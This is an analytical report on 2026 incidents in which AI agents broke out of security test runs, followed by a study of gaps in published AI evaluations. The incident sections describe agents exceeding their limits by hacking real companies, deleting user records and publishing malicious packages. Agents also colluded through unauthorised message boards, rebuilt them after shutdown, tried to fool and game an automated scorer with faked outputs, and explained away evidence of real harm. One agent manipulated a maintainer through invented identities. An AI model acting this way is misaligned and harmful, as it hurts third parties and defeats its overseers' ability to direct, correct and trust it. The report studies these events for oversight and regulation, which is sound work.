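In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed an attack by its own agents, Anthropic searched 141,006 past test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. It described three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and reported a fourth in September. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

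All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. Anthropic told each model that it was in a simulation without internet access and had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. A configuration error had left the internet connection open.

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after it was unable to abandon its task.
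- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name like its fictional target's, in four separate runs. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and it downloaded user data and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
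- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company and stopped when it recognised that the target was real.

In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, because the models' written reasoning kept describing the internet as simulated. On September 9, it changed its assessment and concluded that the models had been misaligned. It found "biased reasoning", in which a model explains away evidence that its surroundings are real, and "recklessness", a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a task.

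The later conclusion is better supported because Anthropic had re-run the models from chosen points with altered information. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring, because the model continued the attack in most of the re-runs.

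Anthropic found no concealment, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task in its four cases. In a separate test not covered by that finding, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access. According to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, a Claude agent in that test invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

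### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The OpenAI incident was larger, and its agents worked together. In July 2026, the company was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on hacking exercises. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and offline, but they used a shared software service to reach the internet and leave one another messages, then attacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data.

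Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, disclosed it on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its models four days later. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

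The agents were trying to cheat on the test. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, examined about 1,300 transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board in a week and 700 joined the attack. Within hours, the agents had found a general way to obtain the answers, but they expected the automated scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. Many attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked and fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this kind of cheating, so the effort could not have raised their scores.

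OpenAI blames four patterns of behaviour: cheating, which training had sometimes rewarded; persistence on tasks that seemed impossible; unauthorised communication; and agents adopting one another's goals. The 898 exercises included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the exercises discussed on the message board.

Newport argues in *Did OpenAI's new model go rogue* that there was no rogue agent, because such a system is built to break into servers, and that the real problem was OpenAI's sloppiness. The charge of sloppiness is justified, since OpenAI had several earlier warnings. But the exercises called for attacks on particular programs inside the test. One agent noted in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "potentially outside intended scope", and the attack went ahead.

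OpenAI restricted the outside review to July 7–13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). For the weeks before and after, the public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI also restricted the review to how the agents behaved, so the reviewers did not assess the company's safeguards or its response.

Meta and Google have also confirmed break-ins by their models during tests. A Meta model entered another company's systems, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

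### Were these losses of control?

Many observers see these incidents as a loss of control. The November open letter to EU leaders described attacks on European IT systems as "loss-of-control incidents", according to Uuk, and 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* argues that people are losing control of AI agents. IST was more cautious, rating the OpenAI, Anthropic and UK cases at Level 2 on a scale from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental compromise of control). It chose that level mainly because the agents had acquired resources without authorisation and had reached real production systems.

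Suppose that losing even one of the three abilities in the definition (to reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system) counts as loss of control. A merely reckless agent can then be out of control, because the definition doesn't require concealment or a hidden goal. Anthropic's findings therefore don't rule out loss of control.

The OpenAI incident meets this definition for part of July. OpenAI failed to direct the agents, which obtained internet access and contact with one another that it had denied them. It also failed to correct them. On July 5 it took the compromised service offline, which also removed the message board, but agents had built another by July 8. When staff tried to shut the agents down, they succeeded, stopping the exercises and removing 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

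Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* reports that Samuel Hammond reserves the term "rogue AI" for a system that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. By that standard, OpenAI's agents misbehaved but did not go rogue, though people can still lose control of a system that isn't trying to escape them.

Anthropic's incidents are harder to classify. Its staff did not try to stop the models during the runs, and the instructions set no limits on where to search. When Anthropic re-ran Opus 4.7 with clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. This looks more like a lack of supervision than a loss of control. Being unable to correct an agent because nobody is watching it is not enough to count as loss of control, since every unmonitored program would then qualify.

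Mythos 5 is the borderline case. Staff can't reliably direct a model that discounts in its reasoning most evidence that it is doing harm, even if unambiguous evidence eventually stops it. Anthropic had made only a preliminary assessment of the Opus 4.6 incident by September. To classify that incident, or those at Meta and Google, an assessor would need to know what each model had been told and how it responded to correction.

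### The Hugging Face incident under four definitions

Whether a company must report an incident depends on more specific definitions. The table shows how four of them apply to the attack on Hugging Face. The entry for California's SB 53 is based on the assumption that OpenAI's models exceed the law's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations.

| Definition | Element | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident, AI Act high-risk rules | A high-risk AI system | No |
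| | Death or serious harm to health | No |
| | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | No sign of it |
| | Breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights | Possibly, if agents took personal data |
| | Serious harm to property or the environment | Doubtful |
| Serious incident, EU code of practice | A model covered by the code | Yes for GPT-5.6 Sol, disputed for the research model |
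| | A serious cybersecurity breach | Yes |
| Critical safety incident, SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or misuse of model weights | No |
| | Harm from a catastrophic risk | No, far below the threshold |
| | Deception to subvert the developer's controls, showing materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |
| Unfair or deceptive practice, US consumer law | Substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh | Not shown |
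| | A misleading statement that matters to consumers | Depends on what OpenAI told them |

The harm hardly matters under the EU's high-risk rules, because a hacking exercise is not one of the listed uses and the EU has postponed the reporting duty. The OECD, which keeps a public monitor of AI incidents, uses a different definition. It counts the attack as an incident because the attack compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure, according to *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026).

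The code of practice fits best. It calls for a first report within five days for a breach like this one, then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

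SB 53 comes closest through its provision on deception, which covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour (State of California, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). OpenAI's agents tried to falsify records of their work, and more than 7% of the transcripts that Greenblatt's team examined contained faked outputs. The fakes the team saw were obvious trial runs aimed at the automated scorer, and the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Lawyers could argue either way about whether a scorer is part of the developer's monitoring, and whether the episode showed materially greater catastrophic risk.

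Anthropic's four incidents would not meet that part of the law's definition, because the models concealed nothing. Under the California law, a model can delete a real company's records without causing a critical safety incident, as long as it doesn't conceal the deletion and the damage stays below the catastrophic threshold.

Liability under US consumer law depends less on the attack itself than on how it affected consumers and what the company had promised. OpenAI says the attack affected none of its customers' data. A deception case would need a specific statement by OpenAI, for example about how securely it tests its models, and evidence that the statement was misleading.

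### Rules that begin at release

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development of AI systems and models "prior to their being placed on the market". The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably falls outside the Act's reporting duties, because those duties apply to models on the market and the main model had not been released.

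That reading is reasonable for the research model, but GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe, as DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out, so OpenAI had reporting duties for it. Greenblatt estimates that Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity, but it did take part in the intrusion. According to the Act's preamble, developers of the most capable models should also evaluate them before their first release, which would be hard to enforce if everything before release were exempt.

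The exception for real-world testing is less useful to a regulator, because it was written for deliberate trials outside the laboratory and OpenAI never intended one. A regulator could instead argue that attacking Hugging Face was not part of the test and so falls outside the exemption. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that the research exceptions don't protect every practice, and that the Act can apply to researchers outside the EU. Anthropic has a stronger defence than OpenAI, because its incidents occurred in tests it runs before releasing models.

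California's law requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, as are incident reports. Platformer notes that nothing in US law required OpenAI to publish as much detail about the attack as it did.

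Product liability, by contrast, usually requires a product that somebody has supplied and a person it has injured. The research model was not for sale, and the owners of the 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's package had no connection with Anthropic. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not detected the intrusions, so they could not have sued before Anthropic contacted them.

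Küsters points to aviation, where independent investigators cover test flights as well as certified operations. That is a better model for AI testing than a duty that starts at release, because the most demanding capability tests happen before release.

### The two inquiries

The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the attacks in October 2026, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on October 9. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to Constantin. In November the office wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices.

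*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the research exemption. The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies. The attack on Hugging Face came before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, although the duties had applied for almost a year.

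OpenAI has filed a report on another episode, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages. A Commission spokesperson would not say when OpenAI had filed the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The date matters because the Act requires reports "without undue delay".

The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) reported that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency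 is using its general power over unfair and deceptive practices, which applies whether or not a model has been released. But it would have to show injury to consumers or a misleading statement to them, and the direct victims here were mostly other organisations.

### Which evaluations could have given warning

The capability evaluations measured how well the models could hack, but not whether they would stay inside the exercise. That takes a propensity evaluation, and Anthropic's earlier ones had found milder forms of the same behaviour. Claude Fable 5 had rationalised price-fixing in a business simulation, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials. Anthropic says it still had no warning of misalignment this severe from its pre-release audits, because it had never tested a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation.

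It has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the exercise was simulated, so these rates may not carry over to real systems.

Testers need far fewer runs to catch a failure once they have thought of the right scenario. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. By the rule of three, a tester sampling such runs at random would need about 70,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful run. In the new scenario, where the failure rate is 80%, two runs give a 96% chance of seeing Mythos 5 fail at least once.

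OpenAI's warnings came from its monitoring rather than its evaluations. Its technical report describes agents leaving one another messages starting on May 12, and an internal team noticed some of this activity later that month. On June 27 an alert led staff to a hacking exercise whose agents were using the message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the exercise. On July 5 staff found that agents had gained administrator access to the shared service. Testing resumed two days later. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded earlier to some of these signals.

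Better monitoring of models' written reasoning might not have been enough. Küsters argues that suspicious passages are too common across millions of runs to be useful alarms. When Anthropic ran its newer monitors on the old transcripts, one that reads a model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.

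A product-safety assessor would have had no injury rate to study, because the research models had no customers. Tests of the released products would have been reassuring. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's normal settings can reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in these exercises by a factor of more than 100, and Anthropic found that Fable 5's cyber filters would have blocked the company's three main incidents. Those results are useful to customers, but they don't show how a model behaves in the developer's laboratory with the filters off.

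A rights impact assessment starts from the people a system will affect in its intended use, so it would not have covered the users of a company that happened to resemble a fictional target. Those users could not have complained until they learned that an AI agent had copied or deleted their records. Data protection law might still help them, since the GDPR has no general exemption for AI that is still being tested.

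## What published evaluations cover, counted

Anthropic did not foresee that its agents would act recklessly because it had never tested them on a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Several research teams have counted what published evaluations cover to find out how common such gaps are. One team found no tests of whether models can evade oversight, while another found that most developers' reports don't mention bias. Much of the difference comes from which documents each team counted.

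### Six popular benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing models. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the capabilities and propensities in the EU code of practice. It included 13 capabilities and 9 propensities, one fewer of each than the final code lists, and a question could count towards more than one. The table shows some of the paper's August 2025 figures.

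| What the questions test | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Hacking ability | 31 |
| Knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |
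| Colluding with other AI models | 0 |

The zeros largely reflect the choice of benchmarks, so these figures don't establish that evaluators test thoroughly for bias but ignore loss of control. The biggest of the six, MMLU, has 115,700 exam-style questions on 57 subjects, and nobody would expect a written exam to show whether an agent can copy itself to another server. Prandi and colleagues started with the tests that five large developers mentioned in public documents. Their initial list included biology tests from SecureBio, which OpenAI and Anthropic both used, but the final six benchmarks did not include them.

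The zeros apply only to common public benchmarks, because developers were already publishing results from more specialised tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists simulated attacks on computer networks, a set of 100 hacking challenges and several tests of AI research skills, all described in system cards by July 2025. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited Anthropic with solid evaluations of its models' capacity for autonomous research and for scheming. The UK AI Security Institute was also testing for self-replication.

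Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies run specialised tests, often confidentially, but argue that these are not part of any standard system of public accountability. That criticism is fair for the confidential tests but weaker for those reported in system cards, although each developer chooses its own tests and the results are hard to compare.

The sorting has problems too. The researchers checked the language model against experts on a sample of 597 questions, and the model found about three-quarters of the capabilities that the experts did. But a sample of that size would probably contain none of the 31 hacking questions, so the check is weak evidence of how well the model recognises rare topics. Some labels also look wrong. The model labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 difficult, expert-written questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and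 the same number as tests of hallucination.

Prandi and colleagues then grouped the labels under the code's four specified risks. Harmful manipulation had 88% coverage because they counted every question on hallucination or bias as covering it, so a wrong answer in a geography exam counts as evidence about mass manipulation. Loss of control had 0.4%, or 844 questions. All but 31 of these concern "misalignment", and most of the misalignment questions ask about ethical theories from philosophy courses.

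### One benchmark for bias

The large number for bias calls for similar caution because a single benchmark, BBQ (Bias Benchmark for QA), supplied 96.4% of the bias questions. The paper's tables give slightly different totals, and the share is 97.1% using the other table.

A typical BBQ question describes two people from different groups and asks which of them did something, without giving enough information to tell. The right answer is that it can't be determined. A model that keeps naming the person who fits a stereotype is biased. The design is clever because no facts in the story could justify that choice.

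BBQ covers only nine characteristics, reflects a mainly Western idea of discrimination and has gaps in its coverage of combined characteristics, such as race and gender. Its more than 50,000 questions give detailed evidence about one form of bias, but they test answers to written puzzles, not decisions about people. They therefore provide very little evidence about who gets an interview, and a BBQ score cannot be converted into an impact ratio.

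### An index that scores loss of control

A public scoreboard from the group EuroSafeAI shows that existing benchmarks can provide some evidence about loss of control. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) selected 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, assigned them to the code's four specified risks and tested 18 models.

The researchers first gave a model each item in its original form but left that result out of the score, because the model might have seen the item in training. They then changed the item's wording, register or framing, or asked the model to reconsider. Finally, they placed the request in a simulated job, with documents, earlier messages and pressure to finish the task. Two language models graded the answers to items without a fixed answer key, and they agreed with human graders about as much as the humans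 agreed with each other.

Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is safer. In the paper's overview, Anthropic scores 75.4 for loss of control, OpenAI 64.4 and Mistral 25.2. The scores are not probabilities, so a 75 doesn't mean that people would keep control of the model 75% of the time.

Users of the dashboard can switch from the average to the worst case, which takes a model's lowest score on each item across all the altered versions. Scores then fall by 14 to 37 points. Emmerson and colleagues present this as weakness that an average can hide, which is partly right, but some of the fall is arithmetic. Suppose a model answers safely 90% of the time, at random, and each item has five altered versions. Its average is 90, but the chance that all five answers to an item are safe is

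0.9⁵ ≈ 59%,

so its worst-case score is 31 points lower even though no version is harder than another.

Users can also decide how much a model's general capability should count against it. With a safety score *s*, a capability score *c* and a weight *w* between 0 and 1, the result is

*s*¹⁻ʷ × (100 − *c*)ʷ.

A capable model with *s* = 80 and *c* = 70 leads a weaker one with *s* = 60 and *c* = 30 by 80 to 60 when *w* is 0, but trails it by 49 to 65 when *w* is 0.5. Choosing *w* means judging whether a well-behaved but powerful model is more dangerous than a badly behaved weak one. Users can see and change this choice, which is a strength of the index.

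The index has other limits. A human checker found that only 83% of the sampled alterations still tested the same harm. In a survey of 21 users, 20 said they understood what a score meant, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent.

The index has no category for discrimination, because it follows the four risks that every signatory of the EU code must assess. A person comparing models on the dashboard would not learn that the code treats discrimination as a possible systemic risk.

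### What developers report about social effects

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, studied many of the subjects missing from the index. They collected 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, including academic papers and leaderboards. They scored the detail on each of seven topics from 0 (nothing) to 3 (enough to understand the result in context). Developers averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators 2.64.

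That comparison favours outside evaluators. The researchers found outside papers by searching for each topic, so a paper on bias was unlikely to score zero for bias and wasn't marked down for ignoring privacy, whereas a developer's report scored zero for every topic it skipped. The 248 sources also include 17 entirely from developers and 20 in which developers tested their own models alongside others, although the researchers labelled those results separately.

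The table distinguishes reports that omit a topic from those that cover it in little detail. It includes only the 186 reports released with models, whose overall average is 0.56. The last two columns are calculated from the quarterly averages that Reuel and colleagues publish.

| Topic | Reports with nothing on it | Average score, all reports | Average score, reports that cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
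| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 0.70 | 2.1 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 0.91 | 1.8 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 65% | 0.72 | 2.0 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 0.66 | 1.6 |
| Privacy | 83% | 0.28 | 1.6 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 0.54 | 1.2 |
| Working conditions of data workers and moderators | 92% | 0.12 | 1.5 |

Developers report less on bias than outsiders do, mainly because two-thirds of developers' reports don't mention it. Those that do usually give concrete results. Outsiders can fill the gap on bias by running their own tests, but they can't do this for working conditions, because only the developer knows whom it hired and on what terms. The researchers found no outside evaluations of working conditions.

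Reporting on some topics has also declined. The average reporting score for bias fell from 0.94 in 2022 to 0.57 in the first nine months of 2025, and the score for environmental costs fell from 1.71 to 0.23. The mix of developers changed over those years, but Reuel and colleagues found declines within individual companies too. Meta, for example, reported bias results in detail for its early models and only vaguely for its latest.

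The researchers interviewed ten people involved in developing models, who spoke anonymously. One, from a company, said bias was not a priority and that in the current political climate "it's something we downplay". The same person said evaluations are often run only if they help sell the product, affect business figures "or if regulation forces us". Another said companies don't report environmental costs because they don't want to look bad. Interviewees thought hateful content got more attention because it is easier to define and could embarrass a company. Others blamed gaps in evaluation on a lack of staff and good tests, which is probably true of privacy.

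Ten interviews are too few to show how common these motives are. The study scored what developers published rather than the quality of their tests, and a company may test for bias without reporting it. It also doesn't show that developers report less on bias than on weapons, because the researchers left out subjects such as biosecurity.

Comparing the reporting scores with the EuroSafeAI index gives a rough idea of whether companies that do well on one kind of harm also do well on the other.

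| Developer | Loss-of-control score (0–100) | Detail on social effects (0–3) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75.4 | 0.51 |
| Z.ai | 65.0 | 0.29 |
| OpenAI | 64.4 | 0.74 |
| xAI | 60.2 | 0.00 |
| Google | 52.9 | 1.30 |
| Alibaba | 52.9 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek | 38.8 | 0.77 |
| Meta | 32.5 | 1.18 |
| Mistral | 25.2 | 0.32 |

Companies that do well on loss of control often don't do well on social effects. Anthropic has the best score for loss of control but gives less detail on social effects than OpenAI, Google, Meta or DeepSeek. Meta is near the bottom on loss of control and second on social effects. The loss-of-control column measures how models behave, while the social-effects column measures how much companies write, so the two can't sensibly be combined into a ranking. A customer who took either column as a measure of general responsibility would be badly misled.

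### Results that outsiders cannot repeat

Developers do report catastrophic-risk tests, but often without the details another tester would need. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked several companies' reports against a published standard for chemical and biological tests. Every report had useful details the others lacked, but all were weak on examples of the test questions and on how the testers had drawn out the model's full ability, which a reader needs to know to interpret a low score.

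Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that the most consequential safety claims are often the hardest to reproduce, because companies routinely withhold the necessary material. They want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to set reproducibility requirements. Test questions about pathogens justify some secrecy, but they don't explain why a company would withhold how many attempts it gave the model.

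Incomplete reporting also affects evaluations outside dangerous subjects. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer* tracks about 135,000 published results, each for a particular model, benchmark and metric. It finds that 78% leave out at least one detail of the set-up, most often the maximum answer length or the settings that control how the model chooses its words. Outside parties produced 92% of all the results in the collection, so developers are not the only ones at fault.

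Counting published results also misses tests that a company ran but didn't publish. Baack and colleagues (2026) describe the benchmarks in system cards and press releases as a curated subset that is unlikely to reflect everything a developer runs internally. If a company ran 20 bias tests and published the best five, the count in each of these studies would include only those five.

### Safety and ethics in conference papers

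New evaluations often begin as research, so counting papers is another way to see what the field measures. Silva and Oduro, the critics of developers' thresholds cited earlier, had a language model read the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted by ten conferences from 2020 to 2025. The model sorted them into AI ethics, AI safety, reliability and everything else. A second pass kept only the papers in which ethics or safety was a main goal.

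Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). That year they overtook ethics papers, which numbered 1,213. The two kinds of paper relied on different evidence.

| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Use data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Use evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
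| Use audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Much of the large difference in the second row comes from the definitions. Silva and Oduro defined ethics as research on the harms that AI causes to people and groups, so we would expect most ethics abstracts to mention such harms. They defined safety as research on understanding, aligning or securing highly capable systems, and most studies of social bias in language models counted as ethics. The instructions also said that catastrophic risk alone did not count as harm to people. An abstract about stopping a chatbot from helping to start a pandemic could therefore be among the 89% counted as mentioning no such harm.

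Silva and Oduro acknowledge that the definitions partly determine the result, and they add measures that don't depend on the sorting. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety. Some of the others found that safety measures caused harm. Filters for toxic language, for example, can treat speakers of African American English worse than other users. An evaluation that counts only the toxic messages a filter blocks would not measure this harm.

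A broader definition of safety would have given different totals. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, counted robustness, a model's ability to cope with unusual or hostile inputs, as part of safety. On papers that both studies covered, Silva and Oduro's labels matched only 27% of Roytburg and Miller's safety labels, but 81% of their ethics labels.

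Most of the safety papers are not about catastrophe. Nearly three-quarters concern interpreting models' internal workings, provoking bad behaviour or training models to behave. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers cover dangerous-capability evaluations, scheming, control or biological risk. Silva and Oduro left out workshops, preprints, company reports and the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, which are likely places to find such work, so the true number is larger. But the conferences' main programmes contain few tests for loss of control and, even among the ethics papers, few audits of the kind New York requires.

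### Two groups of researchers

Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 safety and ethics papers from 12 conferences. By their main measure, 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. Chains of up to five co-authorship links connected 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random.

This is good evidence of a divide, but other parts of the paper make it look less severe. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had keywords from both fields in their work. A single keyword could be enough to put an author in this group, so the share who work seriously on both may be smaller.

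Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few people connect the fields, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains between the fields. But shuffling the labels gave almost the same figure, 53%. Most research networks depend on a few prolific people, and this one may not be unusual.

The separation matters because each group of researchers has methods the other could use. Roytburg and Miller suggest auditing models for bias with the tools safety researchers use to examine a model's internals. They also propose shared benchmarks that test whether a model can resist attempts to get round its safeguards while treating different groups of people equally. Such a test could catch a toxicity filter that blocks harmful messages but also blocks people because of their dialect.

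### Does attention to one harm displace the other?

Critics of AI safety often argue that talk of extinction draws money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Roytburg and Miller call this the "Distraction Argument". A common complaint about ethics researchers is that their recommendations can be too vague for engineers to use.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction argument on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In survey experiments, they showed people news headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits of AI and asked about their concerns. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. People were also more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe to begin with.

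That result is useful evidence against the claim that the public can worry about only one thing. It doesn't settle the matter for evaluators, because their time is limited. A person can become more concerned about both harms in a minute, but a tester who spends a week on a hacking exercise can't spend the same week on job applications. The people in the experiments also had no resources to allocate. Company managers, ministers and funders decide what to test, and they respond to laws, customers and rivals as well as headlines.

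Whether testing for one harm displaces testing for another depends on where the new money comes from. Suppose a developer has 1,000 hours for testing and spends 200 of them on bias. If it moves 100 of those 200 hours to biological weapons, bias testing loses half its time. If fear of biological weapons instead brings in funding for 1,000 extra hours, bias testing keeps its 200 hours. Bias testing's share falls from 20% to 10% in both cases, so a study that measures only shares can't distinguish them.

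The paper counts suggest that safety research grew without shrinking ethics research. Ethics papers nearly quadrupled between 2020 and 2025, while the total number of papers roughly tripled. At the machine-learning and language conferences alone, however, the ethics share fell to 4.2% in 2025. Nobody knows how many ethics papers there would have been if safety had not become so popular.

Developers' reports don't fit either case neatly. Bias reporting declined as safety research grew, but the people Reuel and colleagues interviewed blamed politics, commercial priorities and the difficulty of measurement. Among the organisations that dropped bias, the UK institute comes closest to a case of displacement because it narrowed its work towards security, but ministers also had political reasons to announce the change.

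Records of staff hours, computing power and grants from before and after an organisation began working on catastrophic risks would give a much better answer. Developers and government institutes have these records, and they could publish totals by type of harm without revealing anything useful to an attacker.
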